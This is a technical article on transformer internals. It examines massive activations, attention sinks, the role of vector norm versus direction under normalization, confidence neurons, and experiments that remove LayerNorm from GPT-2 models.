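Measured lengths follow this pattern, but the differences are smaller. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th. The gap of 0.05 between the first two tokens seems too small to explain the sharp distinction between them. Direction probably matters more. Peng and colleagues also found that the first token's vector points in a fairly consistent direction across inputs even before the large amplification.

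Two experiments support the idea that unmixed attention is the cause. In the first, done by Li and colleagues and described by Peng and colleagues, blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens turned it into a sink. In the second, increasing the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but making the token's vector longer did not, as the algebra of normalization predicts.

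The second experiment, from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, makes every token resemble the first by repeating one token many times. An average of identical vectors is that same vector, so in models without absolute position signals, every copy receives the same attention output as the first. All the copies develop massive activations, so none stands out. The sink ratio is the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. For natural text it was 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B, and for repeated tokens it was zero in both. In GPT-2 XL, which adds a different position vector to each copy, it fell only from 77% to 62%.

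#### Full stops and line breaks

Delimiters can develop massive activations in a similar way at any position. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the vector of RMSNorm gains in early attention blocks. Their vectors are therefore longer than other tokens' after normalization, which causes a delimiter to attend mostly to itself in many heads. Its attention output then contains little from other tokens, like the first token's, and the same fixed map turns it toward the trigger.

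Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training settles on delimiters because they carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little.

#### Start-of-text markers

Attention sinks can form without the embedding of the special marker that many models place at the start of every text. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker in three Llama models, the sink weakened only in the first two layers. From the third layer onward, the sink ratio at the first ordinary token was almost the same as it had been at the marker.

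Mistral 7B behaved differently, with its sink ratio falling from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to training with a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to recent tokens. Later tokens therefore cannot attend to the first token, so training is less likely to produce a sink that depends on position. However, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at the first ordinary token of an earlier version of Mistral 7B, also without a marker, so this explanation may not apply to every version.

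### What normalization does to these tokens

After the writing block, the next normalization layer receives a vector with a few enormous entries. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates of size 1 and replace two of them with 1,000 and 2,000. The squares now add up to 5,004,094, so the rms is

√(5,004,094 / 4,096) ≈ 35

With gains of 1, RMSNorm reduces the two large values from the thousands to about 29 and 57, and all the others to about 0.03. The normalized values can never exceed √4,096, or 64, but the two large ones are still as large as before relative to the rest of the vector.

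Any two tokens with these massive activations now give the next block nearly the same input. If their other 4,094 coordinates are unrelated, the cosine similarity between the two vectors is about 0.9992, and even if those coordinates are exact opposites, it is 0.998. In measurements of Llama 2 7B, the vectors of the tokens that will develop massive activations point in various directions before block 4, and their cosine similarities are close to 1 after it.

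Massive activations vary little, and normalization also removes some of that variation. In Llama 2 7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507, each with a standard deviation of about 5.5% of its average. Since their ratio is nearly fixed, they must mostly rise and fall together. When these two values account for almost all of the vector's length, a joint rise just changes that length, which the next normalization layer discards.

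### From a fixed vector to a sink

Since a token's key is a learned matrix times its normalized vector, the key in the example is approximately

k ≈ 29a + 57b

where a and b are the parts of the matrix that correspond to the two large coordinates. Both come from the weights, so the head gets almost the same key whatever the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters for this reason. The model has in effect stored a constant vector in its weights and uses the first token to insert it into the computation.

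A constant key makes a sink possible. If most of a head's queries share a component that points toward that key, the sink token gets a high attention score with all of them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that queries lie closer to the sink's key than to other tokens' keys in heads with a sink, but not in heads without one.

A sink can receive most of a head's attention with only a small positive score if the other tokens' scores are negative enough. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens are often negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. If a head gives a score of −5 to each of 99 ordinary tokens and 1 to the sink, the sink receives about 80% of the attention after the softmax.

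Massive activations draw attention to a token by fixing the direction of its key, not by making the key longer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* compares the first token of Llama 3 8B with the others and finds that its vector in the residual stream is far longer, while its keys and values are much shorter. The first token still gets a high attention score because the angle between its key and the queries is small.

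### What a sink does for a head

The most common explanation of sinks is that they let a head do nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, traces this view to the softmax constraint that Xiao and colleagues pointed to. If no token is relevant to a head and it puts 80% of its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero, only 20% is left for the others, so the head adds much less to the stream.

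Sun, Chen and colleagues describe the sink's contribution slightly differently, as a constant bias. In Llama 2 7B, the tokens with massive activations add nearly the same vector to every later token's attention output. The two descriptions are compatible if that vector is small. Each query can then reduce the contribution of the other tokens by giving more attention to the sink.

Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from the collapse of the first token's vector onto a fixed direction, not from the softmax. However, the small models trained without the softmax had no sinks, so it seems more likely that both matter. The softmax makes training favor a sink, and the collapsed vector is a convenient way to create one.

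The order of events mostly fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where the largest activation jumps with the layer where attention to the first token jumps. The activation jumps two layers earlier in GPT-2 and one layer earlier in Pythia, while both jump at the same layer in Llama. But in Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues observed a sink in the attention block of layer 7, before that layer's feed-forward block writes the massive activations. They suggest that the first token's direction is already fairly fixed by then.

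### Size without much information

Massive activations are a poor example of a magnitude code. Their presence marks a token as the first one or one of a few delimiters, but their values otherwise hardly depend on the text.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the trigger is the size of coordinate 894 relative to the rest of the vector. Normalization preserves this relative size, so the feed-forward block can respond to it. But the block seems to use the magnitude mainly as a switch, since the result is nearly the same vector every time.

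Massive activations also make the other information at their tokens harder for later blocks to read. In the example above, normalization shrinks every ordinary coordinate from 1 to 0.03, so a later block would need weights about 35 times larger to read it at its former strength. The information is still in the residual stream, because the block that wrote the massive activations only added to it. Once late blocks cancel the two large values, the rms falls back to about 1 and the other coordinates are readable again. This may be partly why the late blocks cancel them, since a model must predict the second token from the first.

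### Whether the model needs these values

Tracing can identify a route that trained models use, but it can't show that they depend on it. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token kept about 0.46 of the attention after its massive activations disappeared. Part of that 0.46 is automatic, because the average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1, but some of the sink may have another source. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* also reports that fixing three massive coordinates in Llama 3 8B disrupts the sink cleanly, while models with LayerNorm seem to produce sinks in other ways. Its test used only eight sequences. To find out whether a model needs massive activations, researchers would have to delete them on a larger scale or train a model that never develops them.

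## Probing and perturbing the norm separately from the direction

Massive activations carry little information, but they occur at only a few tokens, and the norm of an ordinary token's vector could still carry some. Researchers have looked for this information with probes and perturbations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. It can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether later computation depends on a property of the vectors by perturbing that property while the model runs, although this doesn't identify what information the property held.

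### What probes can read from the norm

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) trained probes to identify parts of speech in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer EleutherAI model that uses LayerNorm. A probe on the full vector was right 82.3% of the time. A probe on the direction alone scored 81.6%, and one on the norm alone scored 29.7%. Guessing among six equally common classes would give 16.7%.

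The norm alone scored 39.9% at layer 4 but only 19% to 20% at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20, so it holds almost no information about part of speech in the middle of the network. Averaged over seven layers, the full vector scored 91.6% and the direction 79.9%, a gap of about 12 points instead of 0.7. Some or all of this gap may come from training the probe rather than from information in the norm, because shrinking every vector to length 1 can make a probe harder to train.

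Aparin and Gaintseva ran the same three kinds of probe on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Each probe separated two classes, so chance accuracy is about 50%. The table gives the range of accuracy across the seven models.

| Concept and dataset | Full vector (%) | Direction only (%) | Norm only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 58–86 | 58–86 | 51–58 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 72–93 | 71–93 | 45–53 |
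| Toxicity (CivilComments) | 66–84 | 65–85 | 47–57 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 75–91 | 75–91 | 48–55 |

Removing the norm never changed accuracy by more than about one point. The norm alone predicted truthfulness slightly better than chance in all seven models, with an average accuracy of 54%.

The norm-only probe results are evidence against only the simplest kind of length code. A linear probe on a single number can only apply a threshold, so it would fail if very long and very short vectors both marked the same class. The direction-only probes may also detect sizes stored relative to a reference coordinate.

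### How much norms vary within a layer

A norm that barely varies can't carry much information. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) three-quarters of the way through each model and averaged it over ten collections of text, including web pages, stories and code.

| Model | Last prompt token (%) | All prompt tokens (%) | Generated tokens (%) |
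|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0 | 365.3 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 126.1 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0 | 140.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8 | 149.6 | 15.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7 | 99.6 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7 | 220.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2 | 478.8 | 11.0 |

The first token accounts for much of the spread in norm across all prompt tokens. If 99 vectors have the same norm and one more has a norm 52 times as large, the coefficient of variation is about 340%.

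Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, found a much narrower spread at the last prompt token, from 2.3% to 3.6% across seven models. For an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Guda reports 3.2%, while Aparin and Gaintseva report 8.0%. The choice of text probably explains much of this difference. Guda used 40 prompts from a set of 14 short questions, each reworded 16 ways, and averaged over layers. Aparin and Gaintseva's figure for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranged from 5.2% on biomedical questions to 13.2% on news articles. Guda's result therefore shows how much the norm varies across very similar prompts rather than in general use.

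The two studies disagree far more about Gemma. Guda reports 3.6% for a 2B model and 2.7% for a 27B model, against 52.7% for the 9B model in the table. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's wide spread comes from the normalization layers after its blocks, but the 2B and 27B models belong to the same family. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured the spread at the last token of 5,918 question–answer pairs from TruthfulQA in eight models, including Gemma 2 2B, and it never exceeded 14.6% from layer 3 onward. Aparin and Gaintseva's figure for Gemma 2 9B on questions from the same benchmark was 51.5%. The large value may be specific to that model or to the last token of its prompts.

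Guda compares the measured spread in the norm with what independent Gaussian noise would produce. If a vector's d coordinates were such noise, its norm would have a coefficient of variation of about 1/√(2d), or 1.1% for 4,096 coordinates. The 8B Llama model's spread is nearly three times that, even on reworded questions. The extra variation could carry some signal, but it does not have to.

One comparison suggests that the norm is only weakly related to whether an answer is right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports mean norms of 1,665 for correct answers and 1,627 for wrong ones in Qwen3 1.7B, with standard deviations of 312 and 184. Refusals averaged 1,636 with a standard deviation of only 89, perhaps because they use stock phrases.

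### Longer vectors during reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Tell-Tale Norm* that the norm reflects how intensively a model is reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that are more active when a model reasons step by step than when it answers directly. In three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, the norm correlated with the activity of these features at between 0.84 and 0.88.

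This correlation was calculated across layers, and both quantities rise with depth, so they would be correlated even if the norm had no special connection to reasoning. It is harder to dismiss the norm's correlation with the entropy of the final prediction (a measure of how spread out the prediction is), which was between 0.52 and 0.67 within the last quarter of the layers.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the norm bounds the activity of reasoning features, assuming that features are nearly perpendicular and that reasoning adds to the vector without changing much else. Under these assumptions, the squared norm is roughly the sum of the squared feature activations, so a vector gets longer when more features are active. An observer could use the norm to monitor the model, but this doesn't imply that any block reads it.

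One experiment tested whether the norm matters by shrinking unusually long vectors to a tenth of their length in the last quarter of Qwen3 14B. This damaged reasoning much more than shrinking the same number of randomly chosen vectors. But the two conditions altered different tokens, and the tokens with long vectors may simply be more important. Shrinking a vector tenfold also makes every later update ten times larger relative to it, which can overwrite its direction. A cleaner test would set the long vectors to the average norm and compare the damage with the effect of an equally large relative change at other tokens.

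### Rescaling and rotating by the same distance

Vardhan and Teja compared the importance of norm and direction more directly. They moved each vector in Pythia-410M by a fixed Euclidean distance δ, either by rescaling it or by rotating it toward a random perpendicular direction. For a vector h, the scaling factor α and the rotation angle θ are

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖ and θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

They chose the plus or minus sign at random. Norms in the layers they tested were typically 15 to 25. For a norm of 20, a distance of 5 means lengthening or shortening the vector by 25%, or rotating it by about 14 degrees.

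They perturbed every token at each of layers 8 to 15, then measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences. They also tested subject–verb agreement on 200 sentence pairs from BLiMP, a grammar benchmark. The model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence (such as "The dogs run") a higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("The dogs runs"). Without perturbation, the loss was 4.107 and agreement accuracy was 89.5%.

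| Distance | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Agreement after rescaling (%) | Agreement after rotation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1 | 87.9 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0 | 77.1 |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5 | 67.4 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

At a distance of 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling. The ratio falls at larger distances because rotation has already ruined the predictions. At a distance of 10, the total loss after rotation is about 11.2, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. At the largest distances, rescaling can also change the direction, since shortening a vector of length 15 by 20 reverses it.

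Perturbations of the same Euclidean size can change the blocks' inputs by different amounts. A rotation immediately changes the next block's normalized input, whereas rescaling leaves that input unchanged and can cause damage only by changing the stream's size relative to later updates. Suppose a vector has length 20 and the next block adds a perpendicular update of length 6, which turns the vector by 16.7 degrees. If the vector is first lengthened to 25, the same update turns it by 13.5 degrees. The rescaling therefore changes the resulting direction by only 3.2 degrees, while a rotation of the same Euclidean size changes the direction by 14 degrees.

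The distances the vectors moved are consistent with this. With perturbations of distance 5 at each layer, the total displacement at layer 15 averaged 12.7 after rescaling and 35.9 after rotation. If the perturbations had simply added up, with no response from the blocks, eight rescalings with independent random signs would have given an average displacement of about 11, and eight random rotations about 14. The blocks therefore amplified the rotations but responded little to the rescalings. By the last layer, the displacements had grown to 38.9 for rescaling and 123.8 for rotation.

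The ratio was higher in Pythia-1.4B, at 56.8 for a distance of 2, compared with 23.2 in the smaller model. Vardhan and Teja suggest that direction becomes more important as models grow. Alternatively, the larger model may have longer vectors. The same distance would then be a smaller relative change, and small changes give the highest ratios.

### Repairing the damage

Vardhan and Teja next tried to find which components each perturbation causes damage through. They saved the outputs of one component during a normal run and inserted them into a perturbed run. The table shows how much of the added loss this removed in Pythia-410M at a distance of 5.

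| Outputs restored | Rotation damage removed | Rescaling damage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 28.4% (1.03 of 3.61) | 15.2% (0.10 of 0.68) |
| LayerNorm, layers 8–15 | 13.7% (0.49 of 3.61) | 29.9% (0.20 of 0.68) |

They conclude that direction mainly affects attention and that magnitude works partly through LayerNorm. In Pythia-1.4B, attention repair again removed more of the rotation damage, 23.8% compared with 2.0%.

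The algebra of pre-norm suggests a different reading of the LayerNorm repair. Every attention and feed-forward block reads its input from a LayerNorm, so restoring all the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 makes every block there write its normal output. The repair therefore cannot identify a separate LayerNorm route. About 70% of the rescaling damage remained after the repair. This remaining damage must come from the altered stream that the skip path carries into layer 16 and beyond, where blocks read its components in the wrong proportions.

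Surprisingly, the LayerNorm repair removed less of the rotation damage than the attention repair, even though it also restores attention in those layers. This may be because feed-forward blocks partly correct a rotated stream, which the LayerNorm repair prevents by forcing them to write their normal outputs. Guda found that later layers can make such corrections. In seven models, Guda rotated the part of the vector that varied most between prompts by about 100 degrees, and by the second-to-last layer it had returned to within 2 degrees of its original direction.

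### Why rescaling hurts agreement

The agreement results reverse the pattern seen in the loss. At a distance of 5, rescaling cut agreement accuracy by 20.4 points and rotation by only 1.6, even though rotation multiplied perplexity by about 43 and rescaling only doubled it. Rotation may have little effect on accuracy because the test compares two verb forms in the same context, so damage that lowers both probabilities equally does not change the score.

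Vardhan and Teja propose that rescaling does harm because the norm encodes a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. They found a correlation of 0.142 between norm and depth. The correlation is statistically reliable because it comes from thousands of tokens, but it accounts for only about 2% of the variance in depth. Rescaling reduced it to 0.036, while rotation left it at 0.126. This contrast doesn't show that the model uses the norm, because random changes to the norm weaken its correlation with anything, and the rotations preserve the norm by design.

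Rescaling could also hurt subject-verb agreement even if the norm stores no information. For the model to choose the right verb form, attention has to bring information about the subject to the verb's position. Rescaling the stream there changes how much that information counts relative to everything else. No one has tested this explanation, and the experiment covers only one grammatical rule.

### Rescaling at a fixed angle

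Aparin and Gaintseva also studied the norm during steering, in which researchers push a model's vectors toward a concept to change its behaviour. They rotated every vector to a chosen cosine with the concept direction, then multiplied its norm by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The scaling had little effect on how well steering worked, changing task scores by at most 2.5 points.

Making the norm 20% larger helped fluency more when the steering was stronger. At a cosine of 0.3, perplexity rose to 1.71 times its normal value with the original norm and 1.69 times with the larger one. At 0.5, the figures were 7.98 and 6.21. At 0.7, where the steering had already made the text almost unusable, they were 151.8 and 83.5.

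The benefit of a longer vector more likely comes from its resistance to later updates than from having more room for other information alongside the concept, which is Aparin and Gaintseva's suggestion. The concept takes up the same share of the vector at every length, and the next block receives the same normalized input. However, blocks that receive an unusual, heavily steered input may write harmful updates, and these change a longer vector's direction less.

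### Random and natural rotations

The random rotations in Vardhan and Teja's experiment may not resemble the changes in direction that occur in normal use. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that a single typo rotates the vector at that position by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three models, while its norm stays about the same. The effect falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. These angles are much larger than the 14-degree rotations that raised Pythia's perplexity 43-fold, so the damage depends on more than the angle. A typo affects one position, whereas Vardhan and Teja rotated every token in eight layers.

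Rotating activations in random directions can also understate how much direction matters. In a small test, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated steered vectors by a further 11 degrees or so, keeping the norm and the concept score fixed. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated in random directions and by 32% to 43% when they rotated along the directions in which the vectors naturally vary most.

### Results in other models

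The loss result also holds in OPT-1.3B, a LayerNorm model from Meta. At a distance of 2, rotation raised the loss 32.7 times as much as rescaling. But repairing attention removed more of the rescaling damage (34.4%) than of the rotation damage (27.0%), the reverse of the earlier result. This weakens the claim that damage to direction characteristically acts through attention.

In TinyLlama-1.1B, a small model with Llama's design, the loss result reversed, with rescaling doing about five times as much damage as rotation at a distance of 2. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalization may be responsible, since TinyLlama uses RMSNorm. The formulas give little support for this, because RMSNorm and LayerNorm both discard the vector's length. TinyLlama also differs from Pythia in other ways, such as its feed-forward blocks, which multiply two sets of numbers together.

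The reversal could also come from the length of TinyLlama's vectors, which Vardhan and Teja do not report. If a vector has length 1.5, shortening it by 2 makes it point the opposite way, while a rotation of the same Euclidean size turns it by only 84 degrees. Vectors slightly longer than 2 would shrink almost to nothing, and the next update would overwrite them. In either case, the "rescaling" would mostly change the vector's direction.

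Other RMSNorm models do not show the same reversal. Guda tested ten instruction-tuned models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models. At one early layer, Guda left a few directions unchanged, including that of the predicted token, and either scrambled the rest of the vector while keeping its norm or halved the rest. Scrambling changed the next-token prediction by an average KL divergence of 2.846, compared with 0.047 for halving, where zero means the two predictions are identical. After scrambling, 6.1% of the generated texts matched the originals exactly, compared with 38.8% after halving.

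Guda did not match the distances that the two perturbations move the vector. Scrambling moves that part of the vector about 2.8 times as far as halving it does. If the effect grows with the square of the distance, the extra distance accounts for a factor of about 8 in the 60-fold difference, so direction still matters much more than size.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It replaced a single internal vector with a target vector that helps a model answer directly, and varied the target's length. Accuracy depended far more on the target's direction than on its length, and changing the length lowered accuracy only when the target was a quarter of its usual length. Repeating the TinyLlama experiment with distances set as a fraction of each vector's norm would show whether that model is a real exception.

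## Removing normalization from trained GPT-2 models

Rescaling a whole vector does little damage in most of the models tested, but enlarging only one component changes what the next readout receives. In the best-documented use of this in language models, a small group of neurons in the last feed-forward block controls how confident the prediction is. These neurons depend on the normalization layer that follows them. Researchers have also replaced every normalization layer in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling, which helps to show what else depends on normalization.

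### Confidence neurons

A confidence neuron, or entropy neuron, has large output weights but almost no direct influence on which token the model predicts. This is odd because weight decay would normally shrink large weights that do nothing useful. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out what these neurons do in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix maps a vector of 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits, and it almost ignores about a dozen directions in that vector. Confidence neurons write almost entirely along these directions. The effect on the prediction then follows in four steps:

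1. The neuron adds a long component that the output matrix ignores.
2. The final normalization layer divides the whole vector by its new, larger size, which shrinks every other component by the same factor.
3. The output matrix reads only the shrunken components, so the gaps between the logits narrow while their order stays the same.
4. The softmax turns these closer logits into a flatter prediction.

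For example, suppose the readable part of the vector has length 3 and gives three tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A confidence neuron then adds a perpendicular component of length 4. The total length rises from 3 to 5, so after normalization the readable part is three-fifths as large as it would have been without the neuron. The logits become 2.4, 1.2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07.

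Normalization preserves the neuron's signal because the signal is a relative size. The signal also does not fade with depth, because the final normalization comes immediately after the block that writes the signal.

### Separating the direct effect from the effect through LayerNorm

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset and measured how much the loss changed. They found the neuron's total effect by letting the final LayerNorm recompute its divisor, and its direct effect by keeping the divisor at its original value. In the example above, the direct effect would be zero.

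For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects hardly differed. For six confidence neurons, the total effect was substantially larger, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. LayerNorm or RMSNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect of confidence neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B.

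One of these neurons in GPT-2 Small works as a hedge, slightly raising the loss when the model is right and preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where the model can copy the next token from an earlier passage and predicts it with very high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and stopped the neuron from rising above its usual level during the second copy. The entropy of the prediction fell by up to 70%.

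Confidence neurons do not seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that they share most of these neurons, with very similar weights. But this comparison covers only the weights, so the neurons could still be active at different times.

### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed scale

Confidence neurons would stop working if the final normalization layer divided every vector by the same number. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, made this change to every normalization layer in GPT-2 Small. The replacement is

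FixedNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ̄ + b

where σ̄ is an average standard deviation that no longer depends on the token, so the whole operation can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

Making all the replacements at once pushed the loss far above 20 or made it undefined, and fine-tuning could not repair the model. For comparison, a model that assigns the same probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. When Heimersheim replaced the layers gradually, the loss jumped after some replacements, but the model recovered with further training.

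In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data. They first removed the normalization before each feed-forward block, from the first layer to the last. They then removed it from the inputs to the queries and keys, then from the inputs to the values, and finally before the output matrix. GPT-2 XL required 145 separate removals over about 670 training steps of roughly half a million tokens each.

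A fixed scale works badly if some vectors are much longer than others. Baroni and colleagues therefore added an auxiliary loss that evens out the norms at the end of the network:

auxiliary loss = λ × average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of one token's vector, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and σ̂ is the average of σ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text markers, which have unusually long vectors. The penalty still applies to those tokens. An earlier version of the method without this penalty worked on GPT-2 Small but not on the larger models.

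The table shows loss on a filtered version of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The control models had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned control | LayerNorm removed | Gap from the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
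| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

The original model is the best baseline at every size, so the last column includes some increase in loss from fine-tuning itself. Compared with the controls, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and by 0.01 to 0.02 in the two larger ones. Training for longer did not close the gap.

These differences are small but not negligible. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million parameters to 93 million would increase the loss by roughly 0.05.

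### Failure on unusual text

On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original, but the median rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the high average. In each of them, the failure began at a form feed, tab or line break that followed another line break, in a combination that does not occur in OpenWebText. The loss at some later tokens exceeded a million.

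Such losses would be impossible with a final normalization layer. In GPT-2, the loss is at most about 11 more than the gap between the highest logit and the correct token's logit, and normalization limits that gap by limiting the length of the vector that reaches the output matrix. Without this limit, an extremely long vector produces very large logits. Once the losses in these sequences reached the thousands, they mostly stayed high, perhaps because later tokens attended to the oversized vectors.

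Baroni and colleagues built the filtered dataset after noticing high losses at certain tokens. They dropped every sequence containing a token that appears in the Pile but not in OpenWebText, such as the tab character. The small gaps in the table therefore apply to text that resembles the fine-tuning data. LayerNorm may matter more for handling rare inputs than for average performance.

### The first token and its attention sink

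Removing LayerNorm also eliminated the large norm of the first token's vector. In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, this norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network, similar to the norm at other tokens.

The auxiliary loss encourages this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without that loss. With a fixed scale, a vector of length 3,600 would enter the next block at roughly ten times the usual size, which could explain why fine-tuning shortens it.

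Attention to the first token fell much less, with the sink ratio going from 55.3% to 45.3%. Most of the sinks in this model can therefore persist without an unusually long vector at the first token.

This is plausible because GPT-2's position vector can still give the first token a recognizable key. But the experiment doesn't show that sinks would form without a large norm at the first token. The heads had already learned to attend there, and 500 steps of fine-tuning may not have been enough to undo that.

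### Overconfident predictions

GPT-2 Medium became more confident without LayerNorm, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. In the original model, fixing the three strongest confidence neurons at their average activations lowered entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. After LayerNorm was removed, the same intervention had no measurable effect on either.

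This result follows almost directly from the mechanism, because these neurons cannot change the logits once the final divisor is constant. Their weights kept the same unusual pattern after fine-tuning, so the weights alone cannot show whether such a neuron has any effect.

Losing these three neurons accounts for only about a quarter of the 11.5% fall in entropy. In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons in the fine-tuned control did lower its entropy to that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must contribute.

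Another likely cause is the training objective. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, proved that without a final normalization layer, training pushes the last vector to grow whenever the correct token has the highest logit. Multiplying all the logits by a number slightly above 1 changes the loss at a rate of

(average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities) − (logit of the correct token)

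If the logits are 4, 2 and 0 and the first token is correct, the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector's scale is 3.70 − 4, or −0.30, where 3.70 is the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities. Lengthening the vector therefore lowers the loss without changing the order of the tokens. A final normalization layer prevents this because it makes the logits independent of the vector's length. The auxiliary loss used by Baroni and colleagues only weakly limits this growth, because it compares each vector's length with the current average, which can itself grow.

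The overconfidence is much less clear in GPT-2 XL. Average entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.358 in the fine-tuned control and 2.381 in the model without LayerNorm, which was therefore slightly less confident than the control. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was still a little higher, at 0.025 compared with 0.022 for the other two.

### Freezing the scale in interpretability research

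Interpretability researchers often treat the divisor in a normalization layer as a constant, even when they study an ordinary model. Each logit is then a sum with one term for each attention head or feed-forward block. Direct logit attribution uses these terms to measure how much each component contributes to a prediction.

The real divisor depends on all the components together. In the earlier example, a confidence neuron adds a component of length 4 to a readable part of length 3. With the divisor frozen at 5, direct logit attribution gives the neuron a contribution of zero. But removing the component reduces the divisor from 5 to 3, so all the logits grow by two-thirds. Stolfo and colleagues point out that standard attribution methods could easily miss such neurons for this reason.

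Baroni and colleagues measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's attributed contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output before the final LayerNorm. The average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original model and 58% in the fine-tuned control. It was zero in the model without LayerNorm, as it must be when the divisor is constant. Some of the error may be harmless, because a shift shared by all the logits leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

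Some researchers deliberately freeze LayerNorm's divisor. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, argue that letting the divisor change can hide a component's importance. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so LayerNorm enlarges everything that remains and partly compensates for the loss. Freezing the divisor lets researchers measure the component's contribution before this compensation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also describes a method that treats the RMSNorm divisor as a constant when it computes gradients.

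Whether 49% counts as an error therefore depends on the question. Freezing the scale is reasonable for measuring what a component writes toward a particular token, but it gives the wrong answer about what the model would do without that component. It is especially misleading for components that act mainly by changing the divisor.

#### Attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching measures how an internal vector affects the output by copying it from one run of the model into another. This requires a separate run for each vector. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference in each vector between the two runs by the gradient of the output. Researchers had expected LayerNorm to be a major source of error in this estimate, because its gradient is zero along the vector's own direction.

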